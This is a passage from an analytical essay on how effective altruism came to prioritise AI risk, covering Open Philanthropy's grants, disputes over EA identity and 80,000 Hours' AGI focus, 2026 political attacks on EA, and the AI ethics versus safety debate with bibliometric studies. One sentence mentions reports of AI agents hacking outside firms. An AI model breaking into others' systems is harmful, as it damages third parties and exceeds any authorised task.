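Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran, took more than a year to make AI one of its main priorities. In an update from around March 2015, it described AI risk as "highly important and worthy of investment" but ranked biosecurity first. It put AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, partly because Elon Musk had just promised $10 million for AI safety research, which might have left little for anyone else to fund.

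The larger commitment came in May 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky went through the three factors. On importance, he gave at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He judged the problem highly neglected because few organisations worked on it and he knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale.

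Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He wrote that transformative AI might be more than a century away and that work on its risks "could easily be futile". He still called the problem reasonably tractable, because researchers had identified technical questions they could start on and because a patient funder can help a new field grow. The case was therefore weakest on tractability, the factor to which the invented example is most sensitive. Karnofsky acknowledged this weakness, and he committed scarce senior staff time before he knew whether there would be much to fund.

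He also looked for people who disagreed. His team asked 35 AI researchers to talk, spoke to 25, and found fewer strong sceptics than expected. This was a serious attempt to hear from people outside the community, though a few well-known researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined.

The first grants suggest that Karnofsky could separate the cause from the people who had introduced him to it. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 for a year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy had set up a review of five of MIRI's best recent results and recorded "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. In the same month it recommended $5,555,550 over five years, about twice as much per year, for a new centre at Berkeley under Russell, who had a conventional academic career.

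That difference ended in October 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, slightly more per year than Russell's first grant. Nick Beckstead, the essay winner who later ran the Future Fund and who was Karnofsky's housemate in 2016, investigated the MIRI grant. He also investigated the Open Philanthropy grant of almost $12 million that renewed support for the Berkeley centre. Personal ties and formal assessment therefore overlapped, though his involvement in both grants does not make either a bad one.

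### The price of an unpopular view

Early members also had social reasons to keep quiet. Karnofsky recalls that a broad variety of people thought MIRI's views "wacky" and "silly", and AI researchers faced professional risks as well as embarrassment. The computer science professor who feared losing his funding told Taillandier and colleagues that he might work on AI safety "if I were a better person". The graduate student persuaded by population ethics described AI safety as a topic that people chose for moral rather than scientific reasons.

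But someone can lose standing among colleagues and gain it among friends. A small group that outsiders mock may be especially loyal, and its members may take the mockery as proof of their courage. Finding people who enjoyed the group's company for years without accepting its conclusions would help show that argument mattered more.

Karnofsky was such a person, at least until about 2014. He liked the early community's blogs and its habit of spelling out reasons, and he attended its Singularity Summit in 2011. He took this attraction as a warning that he and the community might both be giving too much weight to arguments "expressed in a particular kind of language", and he tried to become more like people with solid achievements. Several years of friendly contact did not convert him. This counts against the idea that exposure to the community is enough to convert someone, although Karnofsky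 was unusually self-critical and may not be typical.

The social and career drawbacks of joining the community also shrank. A student who took up AI safety in 2007 could expect puzzled looks and very few jobs, while one who did so in 2022 could hope for a fellowship, a salary and many clever friends. The unpopularity of the view is therefore much better evidence about the founders' motives than about those of later recruits.

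### Agreement from outside

Later recruits, unlike the founders, could see AI that plainly worked. Olvera writes that AI safety "started with the same math" as the rest of effective altruism but grew as AI got better. It acquired its own training programmes, and many people now join because they care about AI, with no interest in effective altruism. Olvera thinks it is becoming a separate movement in practice. Thousands of people also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and not all of them had spent years on LessWrong. If the worry had been only a custom of one subculture, it is hard to see why it would have spread so far beyond it as the technology improved.

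Critics can answer that the community helped to spread concern about AI. Funders with EA ties paid for many of the training programmes, so not all of the newcomers' agreement is independent. Newcomers may also be worried about different things. Most of the people Olvera knows in AI safety work on issues such as computer chips, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, and many would rather not use the label "AI safety". Olvera thinks that those who put the chance of human extinction above 50 per cent are a loud minority. As a member defending the movement against hostile publicity, Olvera has a motive to make it sound moderate, but the distinction is fair, because someone may think AI is dangerous enough to need laws without thinking that AI safety work is a better use of money than malaria nets.

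It is also difficult to infer from later events why people held an earlier belief, because a gambler who backs a horse for its name may still win. The progress of AI since 2016 has made the founders look far-sighted and is a good reason to take their next warning seriously, but it cannot show whether careful reasoning or a love of science fiction first led them to the subject.

### Intuition and deference

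Critics of the members' view can accept that EAs make these calculations but argue that the calculations leave large gaps, which people fill with their own intuitions and the opinions of people they trust. Taillandier and colleagues reach a version of this conclusion. In their view, Open Philanthropy relied mainly on "entrepreneurial intuition", much as an investor does when backing an unproven company.

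Karnofsky compared his work to that of hedge funds and venture capital firms. He called the approach "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had become more interested in simple, logical arguments that have no clear flaws but make many people uncomfortable. Such arguments are sometimes right, and most people dismiss them too quickly. Still, a group that enjoys them will end up with more strange conclusions than one that doesn't, even if both reason equally well.

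Deference also played a part. Karnofsky reported that as he came to think better of the EA community, he became more inclined to believe that its arguments were well thought through. He decided to give more weight in future to arguments that relevant people in the community took seriously. He thought his changing social circle had also influenced him, though only in a relatively minor way, and mentioned that living with Beckstead had exposed him to more of the community's views. In the May 2016 post he listed the risk that he was in an "echo chamber".

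Karnofsky's candour is rare among funders and makes his account more believable, but it also gives critics a good argument. A member who saw a famous sceptic change his mind might reasonably feel more confident. If Karnofsky changed his mind partly because he trusted members like this one, however, the member would be mistaking some of the community's own confidence for independent support. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

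Karnofsky's earlier scepticism also rested on deference. In 2012 he trusted experts without having heard their reasons, whereas by 2015 he had examined at length the reasons of the people he trusted. The later policy seems better, though those people shared his aims and his way of reasoning. He was impressed that Open Philanthropy's criteria had also picked out farm animal welfare and biosecurity, two other causes that excited EAs. But EAs used the same criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability, so some agreement was to be expected.

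Intuition and trust also shape EA's work on poverty, but there the evidence can correct them. Taillandier and colleagues describe how, in 2012, Giving What We Can lowered its 2009 estimate of the value of deworming treatments after errors were found in the underlying figures. One donor to malaria charities told them that the expected values used by longtermists were "kind of like magic numbers". Another interviewee, a fellow at Bostrom's institute, explained that counting vast numbers of future people had made malaria and deworming look less valuable. He hoped that this was "not the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

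Taillandier and colleagues conclude from such disagreements that EA's priorities changed through "struggles between conflicting moral and economic expectations". Some donors wanted to fund work that was likely to succeed, while others would accept a high chance of failure for a larger possible benefit, and they disagreed about how much future people should count. This conclusion conflicts with both the view that the turn to AI followed logically from EA's principles and the common criticism that the movement simply abandoned reason. The interviews support it as a description of how members argued, but they are less useful for determining which argument, friendship or hunch decided a particular grant.

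The three-factor framework makes one prediction that could help distinguish between the views. As a field gains people and money, the next dollar should do less good there, and members who set their priorities by these estimates should begin to leave. The number of full-time AI safety workers nearly trebled between 2022 and 2025. If the resources for Problem B grew as much and nothing else changed, its score would fall from 500 units to about 180. Some members do reason this way. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that the movement would do more good if people and money spread out into more neglected areas, such as preserving democracy, governing space and preventing AI-assisted coups. However, most of these proposals still concern the arrival of very powerful AI, so a member could follow the advice and stay in the same subject, probably with the same friends.

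## The dispute among members over keeping a shared identity

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), William MacAskill reported that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism (EA) groups on university campuses. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Some people he had met, often deeply involved in AI safety, expected EA to wither away and didn't mind. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. A student who joins an AI safety group may never have to decide whether AI is a more important problem than malaria, and members disagree about how much that matters.

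### The case for keeping the identity

Matt Reardon thinks keeping a shared identity matters a great deal. In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, Reardon describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Local groups have taken neutral names. The essay describes a retreat run by one such group, in a scene Reardon admits to fictionalising. Only three or four of about 25 guests were vegetarian or vegan, where Reardon would once have expected about 70 per cent. A talk on earning to give drew polite nods and offended a few people.

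The numbers illustrate Reardon's impression and are not data. Diet is also a doubtful measure, since a shared identity can preserve customs that do little for the movement's goal. One reader who agreed with much of the essay objected that veganism is among the least cost-effective ways to do good and said the community's obsession with it had always been off-putting.

Reardon's main argument is that an AI safety organisation seeking influence with powerful people has reason to talk less about extinction, work on smaller and more respectable questions, and hire people who don't share its ultimate aim. It plans to use its influence later, when it sees a good way to reduce the risk, but Reardon fears that by then its staff will have forgotten what the influence was for. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, had a summary reading that covered discrimination, copyright and faulty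 self-driving cars before the dangers Reardon considers the real ones. Reardon had met people who had finished the course and seemed unaware of existential risk.

Reardon's remedy is to keep comparing causes and to spend time with people who do the same. Someone who regularly has to explain why their project matters more than fighting factory farming or preventing children's deaths from disease will find it harder to spend a career on a minor point of AI regulation.

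In the replies, one reader distinguished three ways an organisation or its staff might drift. A think tank that wants to prevent extinction can illustrate all three.

In the first, the think tank spends years getting to know legislators and never uses those contacts. There is always another committee chair to meet, and nobody can be sure that very powerful AI is close. The staff care about extinction as much as before, but they wait too long.

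In the second, values change step by step. The think tank hires trade experts for their connections, and the office starts to care slightly more about competition with China. The employees most worried about extinction dislike this and leave, which makes the next change easier. The reader compared this to a story by the blogger Scott Alexander in which Gandhi takes a series of pills, each making him a little more willing to kill.

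The third kind of drift involves status. EAs admire people who are frugal, open to correction and devoted to reducing existential risk, so a researcher who wants their admiration has a reason to do useful work. When she moves to Washington, her new colleagues admire other things, such as quick responses to the news. She still seeks the respect of the people around her, so her work changes even though nobody has argued her out of her views. The reader guessed that this was the most common kind of drift but had no evidence.

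People who make the argument about status accept much of the cultural view, because they assume that EAs work on existential risk partly because their friends approve. The priority may still be right, but the same friends would hold people to a mistaken goal just as firmly. Reardon can reply that EA commits its members to asking how to do the most good, not to a particular answer. In the reader's three cases, however, the goal to protect is reducing existential risk, and someone who kept comparing causes honestly might decide to stop working on AI.

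Arden Koehler, who works at 80,000 Hours, agreed that some signs were worrying. Koehler had also met people in AI safety who questioned whether a prevailing view in their field was best for the world. These are personal impressions.

### What 80,000 Hours changed

Reardon's clearest example of the trend is the decision by 80,000 Hours, the movement's main careers adviser, to shift further towards AGI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains why. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. It now thought AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought people had limited time to influence the technology before laws and norms settled.

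80,000 Hours said it would do "little to no investigation" into careers in causes unrelated to AI. It would keep its old articles online but set a higher bar for listing jobs in those causes on its job board. About 12 of the 38 episodes on its main podcast feed in 2024 had focused on AI, and the staff tentatively planned to raise that share to around 80 per cent over the next two years. They acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected and that they were "taking a bet".

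Members who work on other causes, or recruit students for all of them, described what they would lose. In the EA Forum discussion of 80,000 Hours' announcement, an organiser at the University of Chicago said their group ended its introductory course by asking students to sign up for 80,000 Hours' career advice, and would probably stop doing so. One listener said that podcast guests had brought attention, recruits and donations to subjects such as insect welfare, and doubted that much of this effort would otherwise have gone to AI.

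Rockwell, a commenter replying to 80,000 Hours (2025), was excited about the new direction but "deeply saddened" that the old organisation would no longer exist. Rockwell thought that small newcomers could not soon replace thirteen years of trust and name recognition, and would have preferred the AI work to have a separate name. Nick Laing disliked the cheerful tone, writing that the news could feel like a "kick in the teeth" to people in global health and animal welfare. Laing added that members who had always recommended 80,000 Hours would now have to say they disagreed with it or send people elsewhere.

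Niel Bowerman, appointed chief executive of 80,000 Hours in 2024, apologised for the hurt and wrote that "our purpose is not to get people into EA". Laing answered that the organisation still brought a great many people into EA. Another commenter thought the change was an improvement, since students should know where the advice leads. The Chicago organisers had already felt uneasy about presenting the advice as covering every cause, the same concern behind the old complaint about bait and switch.

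This case complicates the idea that a shared identity protects the habit of comparing causes. 80,000 Hours defended its decision with EA's own principles, especially the willingness to drop one cause for a better one, and a senior employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed that it was applying those principles. A commenter called zdgroff, who works on AI full time, used similar principles to argue the opposite, saying that uncertainty about the top cause was a reason for central organisations not to commit fully to one. zdgroff also cited survey results in which about 30 per cent of EAs said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their own top cause.

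The organisation's use of the label also varies with its readers. On the EA Forum, it wrote that it was "still using EA values". In the version on its own website, it refers to "our core values" and says that the principles of effective altruism informed them. One innocent explanation is that people outside the movement may not know what EA values are.

### The case for a broader movement

People have practical reasons to drop the EA label, and Reardon accepts some of them. A niche name carries unwelcome associations that make alliances harder, and staff at successful organisations worry that talk of everyone dying will put off talented recruits. The name would also be inaccurate for the many people who, by Olvera's account, came to AI safety without any interest in EA.

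Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, argues that AI safety work needs ordinary citizens. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Around the same time, an NBC News poll found that voters felt worse about AI, on balance, than about ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

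Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that organised constituencies will shape the result. The industry is already organised. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million. McCoy thinks safety advocates can match the industry's power only by allying with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety or a data centre near their homes. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, calls these subjects "side roads to get to the destination".

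The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a movement that takes up everybody's complaints will become an "omnicause" and lose its focus on extinction. He also worries that a badly run popular campaign would damage the community's expert credibility and the vague public support it already has. Sherman's experience lends this worry some weight. The Center for AI Safety hired him to direct public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. Transformer replies that political organising gives angry people a better outlet than violence, and cites the climate movement, which grew enormously without a comparable rise in attacks on oil executives.

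In a 2025 survey by Seismic, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. McCoy's side can conclude that people worried about extinction need allies to get it onto the agenda at all, while Leicht's side can conclude that those allies would be the first to give up the issue in negotiations. Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to talk about AI safety, complained that people in the field want absolute proof before they try anything. Nobody has yet worked with such allies for long enough to provide that proof.

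The two positions are closer than they look. For years, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI treated public persuasion as a distraction. They now promote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders. They have sought a larger audience without softening their message. Reardon accepts that an organisation may leave EA off its leaflets, but objects when people who got their ideas from EA disparage it.

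### Attacks on the label in 2026

Opponents can also apply the effective altruism (EA) label to people who have dropped it. In early 2026 Anthropic was negotiating with the US military over its AI model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), talks stalled because the company wanted to exclude two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Hegseth announced that the government would treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In his post, copied to the EA Forum in Peacock's *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026), he accused the company of cloaking itself in the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, though many people who have never heard of EA also object to autonomous weapons.

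The attacks became a campaign in September, after several leaders of AI companies called for slower development. President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a senior department official, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian", and the Trump adviser David Sacks placed effective altruist organisations in a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gold (2026) found in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

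Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, obtained a memo that a Trump political adviser had written and that was circulating in the White House. It accused EA of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". (Some EAs do take the suffering of shrimp seriously.)

Commentators outside the government also criticised effective altruists (EAs). In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged that EAs had used a network of political committees and nonprofits in a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued from the left that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth.

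Anthropic's leaders had distanced themselves from EA well before this. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said of the EA label in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother Dario, the chief executive, has insisted that he isn't a member. The memo still named both as builders of the EA network. Reardon was right to warn that "smart people will draw a line" from EA to AI safety whatever anyone calls themselves. But Anthropic is an unusually conspicuous target with real ties to the movement, and a new name may still help a small group with few such ties.

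The Centre for Effective Altruism has responded to the scrutiny by talking about the movement more. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the Centre's head, Zachary Robinson, describes the scrutiny as a chance to explain the movement to curious people, and cites attendance at an October conference in New York as a sign of recovery. But he also insists that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", and says that global health has received much more money for years. EA's defenders, like some AI safety workers, are thus playing down the link between the two.

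At the conference, attendee Shanil Wijesinghe called EA "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". If that were entirely true, members could carry their values into any job and lose nothing by giving up the name. But members had come to the conference to meet each other, which suggests that they also valued belonging to the group.

The campaign doesn't seem to have calmed the public. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Other things also affected opinion in those weeks, including the company leaders' warnings and reports of AI agents hacking outside firms, so we can't tell from the poll what effect the attacks had.

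### Which predictions anyone could check

A researcher could look for step-by-step drift by comparing the courses and publications of groups that dropped the EA name with those of groups that kept it. If Reardon is right, groups that dropped the name should give extinction less space afterwards, and the employees most worried about it should leave first. BlueDot's case is easier to test, since a researcher could ask a few hundred graduates to name the main risks from AI. Testing the idea about status would take longer. A researcher would have to record people's priorities before they left EA offices for government or industry, because those who leave may already care less about extinction.

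An organisation that never uses its influence is hard to hold to account unless it names the right moment in advance, because it can always say that the moment hasn't come. An EA Forum commenter, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours for this kind of commitment, proposing that it return to its broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said only that it planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong.

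Through January 2026, its announcement referred to "AGI by 2030". The page now says "within the next decade", and a note explains that the organisation thinks AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before. The strategy on the page is otherwise the same. Keeping it is defensible, since 2033 would still be soon, but without a test set in advance, outsiders can't easily tell whether the organisation is being patient or stubborn.

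80,000 Hours also expects urgency to attract new audiences, such as older people, who might make up for those it loses. Its user figures could show whether they come, and surveys that ask EAs how they joined could show whether the movement has lost an important way in. McCoy and Sherman predict that a broader message will bring bigger crowds and more political weight, while Leicht predicts that extinction will drop out of whatever bills result. Anyone will be able to check these predictions by counting the crowds and reading the bills, but no survey can establish whether the movement still aims at what Reardon calls "the good itself".

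Reardon has since started a project to revive in-person EA communities. If it succeeds, some universities will have a general EA group and others only an AI safety group. Comparing their graduates' careers would then be informative, even though students choose which group to join.

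## The view that extinction risk draws attention from present harms

Many people in the AI ethics community think extinction already dominates the discussion, at the expense of people whom biased or faulty software is harming now. Roytburg and Beck Miller call this the "Distraction Argument". In their summary, a focus on unlikely catastrophes diverts talent, funding and attention, which leads to "deferred justice" because fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with a danger that may never arrive. Matt Reardon has the opposite complaint. He worries that AI safety groups say too much about discrimination and copyright and too little about extinction.

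Critics often run four claims together:

- Talk of extinction absorbs public and political attention.
- It diverts money and talented people from work on present harms.
- It helps AI companies by making their products look powerful and the companies look responsible.
- It reflects the worries of a homogeneous group that overlooks harms to other people.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. Newspapers might run fewer stories about biased algorithms while funding for research on them grew, and companies might profit from talk of extinction even if it also made the public more worried about present harms.

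### Attention

Müller and Spielkamp make one of the more careful cases for this view in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch published in September 2025. They take long-term risks seriously but object to how much attention superintelligence gets. They argue that people who treat its arrival as settled ask how to align it with human values, but no longer ask whether anyone should build it, who should own it, or how much water its data centres may use.

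Müller and Spielkamp also object to the longtermist arithmetic. Multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future people gives an expected loss that outweighs any present harm. Human rights are especially hard to include in such a calculation, because many people think that a benefit elsewhere cannot make up for violating them. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that the longtermist framework is "designed to override the other".

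Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, gives the fullest reply in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He points out that attention need not be fixed. If a newspaper has one page a week for AI, an article on extinction pushes out one on facial recognition. But if readers like the article and the editor hires a second AI reporter, both subjects may gain. He calls this an empirical question and cites two early studies, one of them an experiment, that found no sign of crowding out.

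He also thinks safety advocates should rely less on arguments about future generations, because the danger may be only years away. This weakens the objection to the arithmetic, since a 1 per cent chance of killing the roughly eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. Müller and Spielkamp can still object that the 1 per cent is only an opinion.

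Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected them from both. Safety researchers, he found, hardly ever complained about ethicists' work. This is an impression from his reading and conversations, and critics can answer that safety researchers don't need to ask ethicists to be quiet because they already have the public's attention.

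Häggström thinks the crucial question is whether the danger is real. If it is a "ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called it, attention to it is wasted, but if she is wrong, silence would be reckless. He complains that critics rarely argue the point in detail. One psychological reason, he speculates, is that people used to seeing society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that would kill everyone alike. This applies the cultural explanation to the critics instead of the existential risk community, and it has the same limits. It also doesn't fit Müller and Spielkamp, who accept that long-term risks exist but dispute how high they should rank.

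### Money and talent

Müller and Spielkamp argue that concern about extinction attracts resources, citing $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. The figure comes from a 2023 LessWrong post, so it is old, and it doesn't show what the money would otherwise have paid for. Open Philanthropy has roots in effective altruism and might have spent it on preventing pandemics or malaria rather than on audits of hiring software. The claim that extinction risk diverts resources from present harms is more plausible for researchers than for funding, since a machine learning student who wants to study how models misbehave could work on either problem.

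Conference papers give a rough picture of which topics researchers took up. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking ethics papers, which rose from 318 to 1,213. Ethics stayed at about 5 to 7 per cent of all accepted papers, so it didn't shrink as safety grew, though it might have grown faster if safety had been less fashionable.

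Few of the safety papers were directly about catastrophe. Only 28 of 2,182 dealt mainly with scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or methods for controlling an AI that might resist. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Fear of extinction may still have motivated many of these researchers. The count also excludes preprints and forum posts, where much of the community's work appears.

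### The benefit to companies

Müller and Spielkamp argue that extinction is a convenient worry for an AI company. The company keeps its profits if its AI stays under control, and lost profits won't matter if the AI escapes control and kills everyone. Rules against discrimination or limits on energy use, by contrast, would cost the company money now. Funding safety research lets it look responsible while it avoids answering for harm it is already doing. Warning that its AI could end civilisation also advertises the AI as very powerful.

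This complaint fits a company that pays for alignment research while lobbying against regulation, but not campaigners such as PauseAI, whose demand for a halt to training would directly threaten AI companies' business. Häggström accepts part of the complaint, noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk and then kept racing. But warnings can also hurt AI companies. After several company leaders called for slower development in 2026, the Trump administration made effective altruism a political target.

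Even if companies do benefit, the warning may be true, though their interest is a good reason to get a forecast from someone else.

### Whose safety

Effective altruists have been mostly young, white, male graduates, and critics ask whether such a group would notice dangers that fall mainly on other people. Silva and Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he were all of humanity. They conclude that researchers call a harm "catastrophe" or "bias" based on who suffers it rather than how severe it is.

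They quote Max Tegmark, who, when asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, answered that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". They also quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that the threat of digital intelligence replacing us is more serious than bias and discrimination, but they omit his addition that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström had already accused two other critics, Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, of maliciously omitting the same words.

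Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race in the abstract and none name Black communities. Only 11 per cent mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Definitions account for some of the gap. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that they told the models to classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics. They also told the models not to count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so a paper on keeping bioweapons away from terrorists might not be counted as mentioning such harm.

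Their best evidence doesn't depend on sorting the papers by field. Only three of the 254 race-focused papers they examined described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others had found that attempts to make language models less toxic harmed speakers of African American English. A safety feature that harms some of its users is a safety problem in any ordinary sense, but those researchers presented it as a question of ethics.

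Silva and Oduro did not record who wrote the papers, so they can't show that a homogeneous group caused these omissions. They also find fault with the ethics field, whose researchers named Black communities in only 77 of 4,226 abstracts.

### The TESCREAL label

Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres, a philosopher, make a broader accusation. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for what they treat as one bundle of overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (The first four are movements that hope technology will transform human beings, intelligence or the cosmos.) DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, summarises their case, which traces the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They argue that the old discriminatory attitudes survive in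 the movement to build AGI, and that the movement uses the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". According to Time, the institute also studies the poorly paid workers on whom the industry depends, many of them in the Global South.

The label offers one explanation for why so many people who fear superintelligence have helped to build it. If the same machine could bring paradise or apocalypse, people who fear it have a reason to build it before others do. Torres therefore distrusts even those who call for a slowdown. Torres expects them to join the accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly with little regulation, as soon as they believe that somebody has solved alignment. Häggström at first found it absurd to group safety advocates with accelerationists. He now grants that the leading companies' behaviour gives the idea some support, but he thinks the people working on AI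 safety and AI ethics are natural allies against accelerationism.

Other critics object to grouping these movements under one label. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said he had never met a cosmist, although the label groups him with them. Häggström describes the search for links to eugenics and racism as "grievance archaeology". To show that these historical links matter today, Gebru and Torres would need to connect them to particular decisions about what to build or ignore.

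Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the ancestry of these ideas. Engineers normally test a product against its intended use, but a system meant to do almost anything has no definite list of uses, so Gebru and Torres consider it inherently unsafe. Häggström comes close to agreeing, writing that nobody has presented a convincing plan for aligning such a system.

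### Two research networks

Roytburg and Miller presented their network study at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed irrelevant matches, leaving 6,442 papers.

They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that were safety terms, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. They classed 2,874 papers as purely safety (a score of 1), 2,959 as purely ethics (a score of 0) and 609 as mixed (anything in between). They scored authors the same way across all their papers, kept the 4,564 people with at least two papers, and linked those who had written together.

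Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, as the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same field. The share was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher because a link between the fields counts once in the total but lowers the score of both fields. If the fields were equally large and people chose co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links would join people from the same field.

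Co-authorship links safety and ethics researchers less closely than chance would predict. Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random. The links are also concentrated: 58 per cent of the shortest chains between the two fields pass through the 1 per cent of authors with the most collaborators, about 46 people, and 88 per cent pass through the top 5 per cent. This is weaker evidence of separation, because the shares were still 53 and 86 per cent with shuffled labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors.

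The labels also exaggerate the divide. Writing a safety paper together moves both co-authors towards the "safety" label, so the measure itself makes co-authors look more alike. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had mixed records. Someone with only safety papers and someone with only ethics papers cannot have written one together, so every link between the fields must involve someone with a mixed record whom the study counted on one side. The 83 per cent figure therefore doesn't describe two groups who never publish on the other subject.

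The co-author network can't show why people in the two fields work separately, since working on different topics also produces separate networks. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social than intellectual, because the fields share interests such as making models less opaque. That is reasonable, but people with overlapping interests may still need different skills and data. The network also can't show whether either field has taken attention or money from the other.

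### Who counts as working on AI safety

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on papers that both teams had collected. Only 27 per cent of the papers in the network study's main safety category met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition, and most of the rest were about reliability or general machine learning. The network therefore poorly represents the community that worries about extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), also illustrates how much the picture of "AI safety" depends on which work researchers include.

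| Study | What counted as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Mainly peer-reviewed work on making AI safe, robust or aligned | 383 papers, most often about noisy or unusual data |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety keywords, including robustness and explanation | About as many safety papers as ethics papers |
| Silva and Oduro | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | About half as many safety papers as ethics papers |

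Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use their result to challenge the idea that AI safety is mainly about extinction. Their search favours this conclusion because it included the term "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. They also give practical reasons for defining safety broadly. If it means preventing extinction, researchers with other motives may feel excluded, the public may overlook everyday safety problems, and people who doubt the extinction forecasts may resist useful safety measures.

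In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition of the field that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice often reserve the name for work on catastrophes from future systems. How people define the field affects who reads whose work, who gets funding and whom governments consult as experts.

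*What Is AI Safety?* gives an example of how a definition can keep people out. Two teams run similar experiments on an existing model, but only one adds that the results will help to control more powerful systems later. Under the narrow definition, only that team has done AI safety research. Researchers who already accept the community's worries are the most likely to add such a statement, so the definition tends to exclude those who don't.

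Reardon would see a danger in the broad definition of AI safety, because a course like BlueDot's could cover copyright and self-driving cars and still count as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that research on catastrophe would still take priority wherever it reduced harm the most, but not automatically. They suspect that other work would reduce harm more. Someone who thinks extinction is likely would expect research on catastrophe to reduce harm the most by a wide margin, and a definition cannot settle that disagreement.

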